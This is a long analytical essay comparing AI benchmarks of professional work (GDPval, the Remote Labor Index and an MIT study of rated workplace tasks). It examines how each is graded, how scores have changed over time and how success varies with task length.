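The professional who wrote the task has already produced such a PDF, and GPT-5 produces another from the same request and files. An expert in the occupation then reviews the request, the reference files and both unlabeled PDFs, decides which PDF is better or calls a tie, and writes down the reasons. Grading a task for the first time takes an expert 109 minutes on average. No fixed rule determines whether a missing booking step is worse than a badly cropped screenshot, so two experts can reasonably disagree.

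For the launch results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. Suppose the experts prefer GPT-5's PDF three times on the golf-club task, call one tie and prefer the human PDF five times. GPT-5's win rate on that task would then be 33%, and its win-or-tie rate 44%. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, shows the win rate by default, while OpenAI quotes the win-or-tie rate in its announcements.

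A model equal to professionals would have a win-or-tie rate a little above 50%, which people often treat as the point of equality, because ties count for both sides. If two equally good professionals competed and experts called a tie in 10% of cases, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Patwardhan and colleagues report no score for a second professional, so the point of equality can't be checked directly. METR's maintainers rejected enough human patches to suggest that such a baseline is worth measuring.

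### Results at launch

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, 47.6%, of the seven models OpenAI tested for the launch. GPT-5 scored about 39%, compared with 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in spring 2024.

The figures for the OpenAI models come from the cost analysis, where Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of cases in which the model's work was "rated better". Read literally, this definition excludes ties, so GPT-5's win-or-tie rate would be higher than 39% and its gap to Claude would be smaller than nine points.

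With 220 tasks, the score of a model like Claude has a margin of error of 2 to 7 points from sampling error alone. The margin is 2 points if all 1,980 verdicts are treated as independent, and 7 points if the nine verdicts on each task are treated as a single observation.

The grading was also less blind than intended. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the writing as it was. Its own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who recognised these habits could have rated the AI's work higher or lower because of them, and the results don't show which.

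When two experts graded the same output, they agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Two graders who chose at random between the model and the human would agree 50% of the time. Averaging nearly 2,000 verdicts removes much of this noise, but random verdicts still pull scores towards 50%, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones.

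GDPval's comparison between companies is less rigorous than its comparison with professionals because it compares products as well as models. OpenAI ran its own models with web search, a code interpreter and extra software libraries, but it ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' apps so that they could use features such as Claude's file creation.

### Scores since launch

The newest score that OpenAI's researchers present as a comparison by experts is about 74%, for the best model on the 2026 poster. Several other models there also exceed 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports higher scores, but it is unclear whether people or a model graded them.

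| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% (possibly wins only) | Experts |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts |
| 2026 poster | Best model | About 74% | Experts |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Unclear |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Unclear |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Unclear |

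The rise from 48% to about 74% is too large for sampling error to explain. The April figures probably reflect further progress, but a change of grader could account for some of the difference. Scores known to come from an automated judge, such as those from OpenAI's grading service or the separate GDPval-AA ranking, don't belong in this series.

Some of the progress may also be specific to this kind of task. In 2025, OpenAI further trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did. Such training makes a higher GDPval score weaker evidence of better work on different kinds of tasks.

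By April 2026 the benchmark was also becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by only two points, and the more expensive Pro version of each scored slightly lower than the standard one. When models are compared with the original human work, disagreement between graders limits how high they can score in practice. If graders chose at random in a fifth of comparisons, a model whose work was better every time would still score only 90%. Researchers can replace the human deliverables with work by stronger and stronger models, which is why Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit as one of GDPval's advantages.

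OpenAI has not reported GDPval results for every new model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page from September 2026, leaves them out and reports other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4%, and a set of internal data science tasks, on which it scored 40.9%. OpenAI may have preferred these tests because they leave much more room for improvement than GDPval.

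### Why experts preferred one piece of work

The experts' written reasons show where the models tested at launch fell short. For a later version of the paper, prepared for the ICLR 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues used an AI model to sort these reasons into categories. The table combines their detailed categories into three groups, as a share of all comparisons:

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
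|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing files, content or visuals, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failure to follow instructions was the most common fault for all four models. In the golf-club task, this could mean leaving out a booking step or delivering a Word file instead of the requested PDF. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver a promised file. According to the paper's list of file formats, their apps could output little besides plain text, which may explain part of their deficit.

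OpenAI summarized the launch results by saying that Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The evidence for Claude's lead on appearance is much stronger. Claude had clearly fewer formatting faults and got the best results for every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The difference in factual errors was only nine comparisons out of 1,980. In the original paper, GPT-5 also had the fewest problems following instructions, but in the later count Claude had slightly fewer.

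For both models, these faults explain at most about a third of the losses. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but these faults add up to only 15% of comparisons. In the remaining losses, the expert's reason was unclear or didn't fit a category, and the human version may often simply have been better.

The low rate of factual errors is weak evidence that the documents were accurate. An expert who spends under two hours comparing two pieces of work, each equivalent to most of a day's work, will miss some mistakes, and the count includes only the mistakes that experts mentioned. Experts seem to have underreported even visible faults. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI removed them with a better prompt, yet broken formatting appears as the reason in only 5% of GPT-5's comparisons.

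### How bad the losing work was

A win-or-tie rate doesn't distinguish a document that narrowly lost from one that was dangerous, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how serious the failure was in a set of GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human version. The right-hand column below assumes that GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, which is the most it can have lost.

| Rating by the second expert | Share of losses | Rough share of all comparisons |
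|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | 3% | 2% |
| Bad: not fit for use | 26% | 16% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human version | 48% | 29% |
| Better than the human version | 23% | 14% |

Only 39% of GPT-5's outputs won or tied, but about 82% would have been usable if all the wins and ties were also acceptable. The engineer's ten scripts in the first section showed the same difference between measures. However, nobody checked whether the wins and ties were acceptable, so some may not have been usable. "Acceptable" is also a looser standard than the one METR's maintainers applied.

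The second experts thought that GPT-5 had won 23% of the comparisons it was first judged to have lost. Adding these cases to its score would be a mistake, because Patwardhan and colleagues asked for a second opinion only on the losses, and a second look at the wins would presumably have turned some of them into losses. The 23% is in line with how often experts disagreed in general.

Catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or insults to a customer, make up 2% of all outputs. The average public task costs $361 in professional wages, so a firm that used the outputs without hiring a professional or reviewing the work would save about that much per task. At roughly one catastrophe per 55 tasks, an average loss of $20,000 per catastrophe would wipe out the saving, and a wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent filing could easily cost that much. Professionals also make terrible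 mistakes, but GDPval has no severity ratings for the human work, so it can't show whether professionals or models make more of them.

### Ratings by task length

Patwardhan and colleagues also broke down the launch results by task length. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. These expert judgments, which cover many occupations, are evidence that the quality of AI work falls relative to professional work as tasks get longer.

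It is less clear how much of the decline is due to length itself. Long tasks may come from different occupations than short ones, or require more files and more complicated layouts, and the breakdown doesn't control for these differences. The groups are also small. Only about a quarter of the 220 tasks take less than two and a half hours, so the shortest group has at most about 55. Professionals may also produce better work when a task gives them more time, in which case a model could lose more often on long tasks even if its own work was equally good at every length. Patwardhan and colleagues report no slope for the decline, so one can't compare it directly with β in METR's formula.

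Neither OpenAI nor anyone using the public tasks appears to have published such a breakdown for newer models. An overall score can't replace it. GPT-5.5's 84.9% might mean that length no longer matters and the model scores about 85% at every length. It could also mean 95% on the shorter three-quarters of the tasks and 55% on the longest quarter, which take ten hours or more. In that case, a manager would be unwise to delegate a two-week project based on the average.

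The effect of length also matters for how much time the models save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model first, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, H the time the expert needs to do the task, and w the win rate. For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An expert working without AI needs 404 minutes, so trying GPT-5 first makes the work only 1.12 times as fast, even though the model itself is 90 times faster than the expert. With GPT-4o, which wins far less often, the expert loses time.

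If the win rate w rose to 84.9% and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 175 minutes, making the work 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect win rate would make it only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have to review everything. In practice, experts may save more time than this, since they can often repair a weak document instead of starting again, and reviews should get quicker as they gain experience.

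But the formula uses the average win rate and the average task length, so it overstates the savings if the model loses mostly on long tasks. For example, a model might win 60% of the time on a 2-hour task and 20% of the time on a 12-hour task. The averages are 7 hours and 40%, so the formula predicts 0.6 × 7, or 4.2 hours of rework per task. The actual figure is the average of 0.4 × 2 and 0.8 × 12, which is 5.2 hours. Adding 1.8 hours for review brings the total to 7 hours, the same as doing the work without the model.

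### Complete instructions and a single attempt

GDPval tasks come with unusually complete instructions. The golf-club request names the two files to use, explains what each is for and describes the finished PDF. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. At work, however, somebody usually has to find out what the client wants before such a request can be written.

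To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They don't report how professionals would have done with the same short requests, so some of the drop may reflect information nobody could have guessed. The test also doesn't allow clarifying questions, which an employee would probably have asked.

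GDPval also treats each output as a first and final draft. It doesn't test whether a model can revise a legal brief after hearing from the client, or decide after talking to the client that a brief is the right response, both examples that OpenAI gives in its announcement. It also excludes work that depends on private information, specialised company software, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. A high score on lawyers' tasks is therefore good evidence that a model can draft a document from a clear request, but weak evidence that it can do the rest of a lawyer's job.

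## Freelance projects judged as a client would: the Remote Labor Index

A freelancer usually gets paid once the client accepts the finished work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) benchmark applies this standard to AI agents. The benchmark comes from researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Its 240 projects include 3D product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio editing and browser games (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Professionals had already completed all of them, mostly for paying clients.

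The projects took these professionals 28.9 hours on average, about four times as long as the average GDPval task. A few very long projects, of up to 450 hours, raised the average, and the median was 11.5 hours. The median price was $200.

### Where the projects come from

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They rejected more than half of the 550 projects they collected this way and added a few dozen from other sources. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable, which is the standard for judging the AI's work.

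The Remote Labor Index (RLI) excludes projects that require a team, conversations with the client, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. Evaluators also had to be able to view every file in a web browser. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), attributes RLI's heavy share of visual and multimedia work to the browser requirement. Content writing is missing because AI systems could already do many of those projects. An automation rate of 16% on RLI therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 16% of all remote work.

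The freelancers reported their own hours, which are missing for 16% of the projects. The reported hours closely track the reported prices, and Brand and Burnham take this as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic. But this is weak evidence, because the same person supplied both numbers and may have charged by the hour.

### How evaluators judge a deliverable

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the professional's files and the agent's files, and gives the agent's work one of three ratings:

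1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a 2 or a 3.

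RLI's automation rate combines an acceptance rate with a win-or-tie rate, and its scale has no clear place for work that is acceptable but slightly weaker than the professional's. In GDPval, nearly half of the GPT-5 documents that lost to the professional's were of this kind. If RLI's evaluators give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work clients would accept. Evaluators are instructed to forgive minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones, which works in the agents' favour.

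Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with 109 minutes in GDPval. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and in 2025 most deliverables had an obvious one. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly failed. However, finding no errors in a sample of 50 is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's score at launch.

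Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The rechecks are much better evidence that the ratings are sound.

Unlike METR's maintainers, RLI's evaluators also knew which deliverable came from an AI, and their training covered common AI faults. Like GDPval, RLI doesn't score a second professional's work on the same projects. A second professional would presumably fail some of them too, especially where taste matters.

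### Redesigning a ring

In one project, a client wants a new version of their engagement ring, with the rectangular emerald-cut centre stone changed to a marquise cut, an oval with pointed ends. The agent receives a photo of the ring and a table of its specifications. It has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Scale AI described a 2025 attempt by an agent at what is probably the same project. The agent ignored the photo and submitted two pictures from an image generator. Both looked amateurish, and they showed two different rings.

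The agents of 2026 came much closer to acceptable work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares rings designed by three newer models and finds that the one by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was far better than earlier attempts. But the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded shape. The Center judged the design unprofessional and not acceptable as finished work.

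Another project is to redesign an apartment bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was bare and malformed. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file. An automated grader that checked for a 3D file and some images in the right format would pass both the bathroom design and the ring with bad prongs.

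### Why deliverables failed at launch

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the reasons evaluators gave in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. The shares add up to more than 100% because a deliverable can have several faults.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
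| Broken or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty or corrupt files |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes between views |

Poor quality is the most common fault, but evaluators recorded it in fewer than half of the deliverables. Agents therefore often failed at something more basic than professional craft. However, evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, so they may not have recorded poor quality in work that also had missing files.

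The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. For instance, agents separated vocals from a backing track and wrote code for interactive charts. Manus, a commercial agent, made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photos. Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch and bad at complex editing. The first ring attempt fits this pattern, but the pattern is tentative because the audio successes include editing and the best agent succeeded on only six projects.

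Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still lists the 2025 shares for each type of failure. Updated shares would help show whether agents now fail mainly on professional quality, as Fable 5's ring suggests, or still deliver many incomplete projects.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus had the highest automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%. These are the main results since then, with the number of successful projects that each rate implies:

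| Agent | Automation rate | Successful projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Manus | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | About 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. Some reports from that month, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. According to the article, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and counting the 22 missing projects as failures would lower it to 14.6%. The leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety now give 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240. Evaluators may therefore have judged the missing projects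 later, though neither source explains the change.

Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval would be about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

No new RLI scores seem to have come out since July. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work, aren't on the leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still describes current scores as in the low single digits, which is out of date.

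### Better models or better working conditions

The agents of July 2026 also had much more time and better tools than those of 2025. At launch, the researchers' own computer-use scaffold stopped after an hour by default and, according to Brand and Burnham, came with little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now gives each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticises the work so that the first can revise it.

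The spending limit also rose, from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The old limit can't have held the agents back, because they spent only $2.34 on average and none reached $30. If the higher limit matters now, it is because longer sessions and repeated revisions cost more.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same applications and time limit. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this mostly offset its higher price per token. The 7.5-point difference between their scores therefore probably comes mainly from the models rather than their working conditions, and it accounts for more than half of the 13.3-point rise since launch.

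The other 5.8 points, from Manus to Opus 4.8, are harder to explain. Brand and Burnham report that some of the improvements, including more software and a longer time limit, were already in place when Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so those changes alone evidently weren't enough for a high score. The critic and the newer scaffolds might have helped more, but nobody appears to have tested this by running a 2025 model under the conditions of July 2026.

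Better conditions may also matter more for better models. Fable 5 might have scored far below 15.8% with one hour and hardly any software, in which case the improvement depended on both the better model and the better conditions. Its current score may still understate what it can do. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents have to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

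### Success by project length

Once the newer models had enough successes to compare, the Center for AI Safety tested whether RLI results could be used to estimate a time horizon. It grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that METR's time-horizon model fits these results poorly, declined to report a horizon, and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

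This was the right decision, because any horizon would depend almost entirely on the slope, β. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds on about 16% of projects overall. With a β of 0.6, the value for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, its 50% horizon on RLI would be about half an hour. With a β of 0.3 it would be about two minutes, and with 0.1 a few milliseconds. If success rises with length, β is negative, and the formula would predict that Fable 5 reaches 50% only on extremely long projects, which at a β of −0.1 would take a person about 25,000 years.

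#### How much a flat result can rule out

Fable 5's roughly 38 successes are too few to give precise success rates by project length. About 200 projects have a recorded human time, so four equal groups would have about 50 projects and eight successes each. The 95% interval for eight successes out of 50 runs from 8% to 28%. GPT-5.5 would have only about three successes per group, so one more would raise a group's rate by a third.

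However, the projects vary greatly in length, which makes a steep decline easier to detect. The table shows the results that would be expected for Fable 5 at different slopes, assuming a log-normal distribution of project lengths with the published mean and median. Mazeika and colleagues found that the lengths roughly follow such a distribution.

| Group of projects | Typical human time | β = 0.6 | β = 0.3 | No effect of length |
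|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 2.4 hours | 29% | 22% | 16% |
| Second quarter | 7.5 hours | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 18 hours | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Longest quarter | 55 hours | 6% | 10% | 16% |

If the slope (β) were 0.6, Fable 5 would succeed on about 15 of the shortest 50 projects and three of the longest 50, a difference that chance would very rarely hide. But even a perfectly flat result would not rule out a slope of up to about 0.3 at the usual 95% level. Success on the longest projects could still be half as high as on the shortest, which would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to delegate.

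Errors in the reported hours weaken the test somewhat. If freelancers are typically off by a factor of two, the measured slope would be about a quarter shallower than the true one, and the limit would rise from 0.3 to about 0.4, still below METR's slope for Opus 4.6. The flat results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 add some support, but less than two independent tests would, because all three models attempted the same projects and probably succeeded on many of the same ones.

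At launch, the test would have been nearly useless, because six successes are too few to distinguish a slope of 0.6 from zero. But the prices of those six projects are at least compatible with a flat relationship. Mazeika and colleagues value Manus's successful projects at $1,720 in total, an average of $287. That average is less than half the mean price of $633 but above the median of $200, so Manus wasn't succeeding only on the cheapest projects, which also tend to be the shortest.

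Like any acceptance rate, the automation rate also can't show whether failed work gets worse as projects get longer. Fable 5 failed about 84% of projects, so this limitation applies to most of its work. Ratings of how close each deliverable came to acceptance would be a much more sensitive test.

#### Why length might not matter on RLI

The Center for AI Safety attributes the flat result to the variety of the projects. It accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within some fields, such as coding, but says that across all remote work, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. For example, a professional can sometimes transcribe music quickly, but current models still cannot do it. Models can also finish some digital art or coding tasks in minutes when a person would need hours.

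The public projects partly show why. Brand and Burnham list 60 hours for an earbuds project with five short product animations and their 3D models. The apartment redesign took 22 hours, although its brief includes three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a set of technical plans. The time a person spends on such work depends heavily on manual detail, and an agent may handle some of that detail quickly but be unable to do the rest.

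If this explanation is right, length could still affect success within each kind of work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones, but on only 5% of short animation projects and 2% of long ones. If 100 short projects include 20 in coding and 80 in animation, the agent succeeds on 12. If 100 long projects are split evenly between the two fields, it succeeds on 11. The overall success rate barely changes with length, even though longer projects are much harder in both fields.

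To test this, researchers would have to compare short and long projects of the same kind. RLI is currently too small for that, because its 38 successes across 23 categories average fewer than two per category. The choice of projects might also have flattened the curve. If the writing projects left out of RLI were mostly short, including them would have raised the success rate on short projects.

OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate ordinary computer programs, produced partly similar results. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that the best agent completed 20.6% of its 108 tasks and that performance fell sharply as the tasks got longer. Evidently, a decline can show up even when the success rate is low. Length plausibly matters more in OSWorld 2.0 than in RLI because its tasks all require operating software through many steps. But they also range from finance to customer support,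 which suggests that mixing different kinds of work doesn't always hide the effect of length.

Brand and Burnham suggest that RLI scores are so much lower than GDPval scores partly because RLI projects are longer and partly because AI is generally weak at multimedia work. If agents do about as well on 55-hour RLI projects as on two-hour ones, the weakness at multimedia work probably explains more of the difference. A two-hour animation would then be a riskier job to give an agent than a much longer report.

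## Workplace text tasks rated by experienced workers: the MIT study

MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, has tested almost only written work, which the Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected 60,845 ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. The raters, who had experience in the relevant occupations, considered about 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, and this share fell only slightly as tasks got longer.

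The title refers to two ways AI might spread through the labour market. If success falls steeply with task length, each new model suddenly succeeds at a range of tasks that the previous one failed, like a wave that knocks over a few people at a time. If success depends only weakly on length, each new model gets somewhat better at nearly everything, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the rising tide fits their data much better. Their July 2026 version replaces an April preprint that had only about 17,000 ratings.

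### From a job description to a rating

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 reviewed 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words or less and containing all the information needed for an answer. The July results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

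Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, received the same prompt and could write up to 700 words. The raters came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. They lived in the United States and had at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each rater first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then scored answers from five different models. Nobody told the raters that AI had written the answers. The scale, whose full wording appears in Mertens and colleagues' April preprint, asks how a manager would see the answer:

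| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Not useful without complete, extensive or substantial rework |
| 4 to 6 | Useful after major, moderate or minor edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits, of minimally sufficient quality |
| 8 | Usable without edits, of average quality |
| 9 | Usable without edits, of superior quality |

The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, the mean was 10.6 hours, and a tenth of the tasks had estimates of 25 hours or more. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, mostly because raters had failed attention checks, rushed, contradicted themselves or given implausible times.

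In one five-minute task, a restaurant's till has broken down and a server has to write three bills by hand. Two of the bills share a plate of calamari that costs $6 during happy hour, so each should include $3. One model split the cost correctly. Another put $6 on both bills and overcharged the table by $6.48 with tax, a mistake that a simple program could have caught.

Another example asks a hotel manager to schedule the staff for a busy weekend, using no more than 760 working hours. One model gave only the number of people on each shift and asserted that the roster met the rules, which the rater found confusing. A better answer listed the hours of every shift and named the staff outside housekeeping, so the manager could check the total hours and the named staff's rest periods. The shifts add up to 402 hours in the first roster and 514 in the second, so an automated grader that checked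 only the 760-hour limit would pass both.

### Success at three levels of quality

The raters gave 60% of the answers at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9. At most 10% scored below 4, so at least 30% fell in the middle of the scale and needed only edits.

For each level of quality, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

p = σ(α + β log₁₀ t)

Here p is the predicted chance of reaching that level, σ is the same function as in METR's formula, and t is the task length in minutes. For sufficient quality, α is 1.017 and β is −0.269. A one-hour task has a log₁₀ t of 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.017 − 0.269 × 1.78, or 0.54, which gives a predicted success rate of 63%. For a ten-hour task, the log-odds fall to 0.27 and the predicted success rate to 57%. If t were entered in hours, the formula would give 71% at the median task length, far above the rate from the raters.

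| Quality | α | β | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (7 or more) | 1.02 | −0.27 | 68% | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| Average (8 or more) | 0.56 | −0.26 | 57% | 52% | 46% | 42% |
| Superior (9) | −0.53 | −0.21 | 32% | 29% | 25% | 22% |

The figures for average and superior quality are approximate because they combine separate results for larger and smaller models. METR's formula uses natural logarithms and the opposite sign, so the first slope in the table corresponds to a β of about 0.12 in that formula.

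Success declines slightly but quite regularly as tasks get longer. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the tasks into ten length ranges, average success fell by 6.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, and a straight line explained 91% of the variation between the ranges. Length is still a poor predictor of whether a particular answer will be usable, since more than half of the longest tasks get a usable answer and about a third of the shortest don't.

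The gap between the success rates for sufficient and superior quality narrows slightly with task length, from about 36 percentage points on ten-minute tasks to 32 on ten-hour tasks. The share of sufficient answers that are also superior falls from about 48% to 44%, so the narrower gap does not mean that models do relatively better work on the long tasks they can do. About half of the narrowing occurs because the curve for superior quality is a little flatter, and the rest because an equal fall in log-odds lowers the success rate by fewer percentage points when it is already well below 50%. The gap between sufficient and average quality stays at about 11 points.

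### Differences between occupations

The July results divide the tasks into 22 job families. These seven show the range:

| Job family | Sufficient answers | Average task length | Slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (0.19) |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 (0.11) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (0.07) |
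| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 (0.06) |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 (0.06) |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 (0.08) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (0.20) |

Success rates are highest in manual occupations such as repair, construction and production, probably because the study covers only the written part of these jobs. A model can write a sound plan for replacing a pump, but a mechanic still has to replace it. Success rates are lower in law and engineering, where the document is often the main product.

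Success clearly falls with length in 11 of the 22 families, and those 11 supply 77% of the ratings. In the other 11, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter there, because most of those families have few ratings. Legal tasks, for example, have only 600, and the results are compatible with a slope as steep as −0.3. The April preprint found a clear decline in only about a quarter of the families, and its steepest slope was −0.93. The current results use more than three times as much data and show a clear decline in half of the families, with a steepest slope of −0.39. More of the flat families may turn out to have a slope as the survey continues.

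Mixing different kinds of work exaggerates the effect of length in the MIT data, whereas it may have hidden an effect on the Remote Labor Index. Occupations with long tasks, such as engineering and management, tend to be ones where models do worse regardless of length. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupation, the slope shrank from −0.24 (the value after adjusting for the raters' backgrounds) to −0.17. With the smaller slope, a tenfold increase in length means a loss of about 4 points from a starting point of 60%. An engineer deciding which of two reports to hand to a chatbot therefore learns very little from how long each would take to write.

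### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues compared models estimated to have more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with smaller ones, and models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024. Their fitted curves for sufficient quality give these rates:

| Models | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 63% | 59% | 53% | 50% |
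| Larger | 73% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| From 2023–24 | 63% | 58% | 51% | 47% |
| From 2025 | 71% | 66% | 60% | 56% |

Larger models do better on tasks of every length, but their lead shrinks from about 10 points on the shortest tasks to 6 on the longest. The lead of newer models stays at 8 or 9 points throughout. Both patterns remain when the analysis includes size and release date together, so the newer models' advantage on long tasks isn't just due to size. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in combining smaller steps, which a larger model doesn't automatically get. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The size groups are rough because several companies don't publish their models' sizes.

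Each generation of models got higher ratings than the last, but ratings still fell with task length at about the same rate. A separate test on the best models of each quarter also found no significant change in that rate over time. So newer models, which generally have longer time horizons, were rated higher on long tasks mainly because they were rated higher on tasks of all lengths.

### The projection to 2030

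The projection uses the best models from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% to over 70% in that period. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to 31,596 ratings of those models:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 log₁₀ t + 0.411 R

R is the model's release date in years after the start of 2023. Each additional year raises the log-odds of success by 0.411, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. For a ten-hour task, the equation gives a success rate of 66% for a model released in August 2025. For a model released in January 2030, the odds would be about six times as high and the success rate would be 92%.

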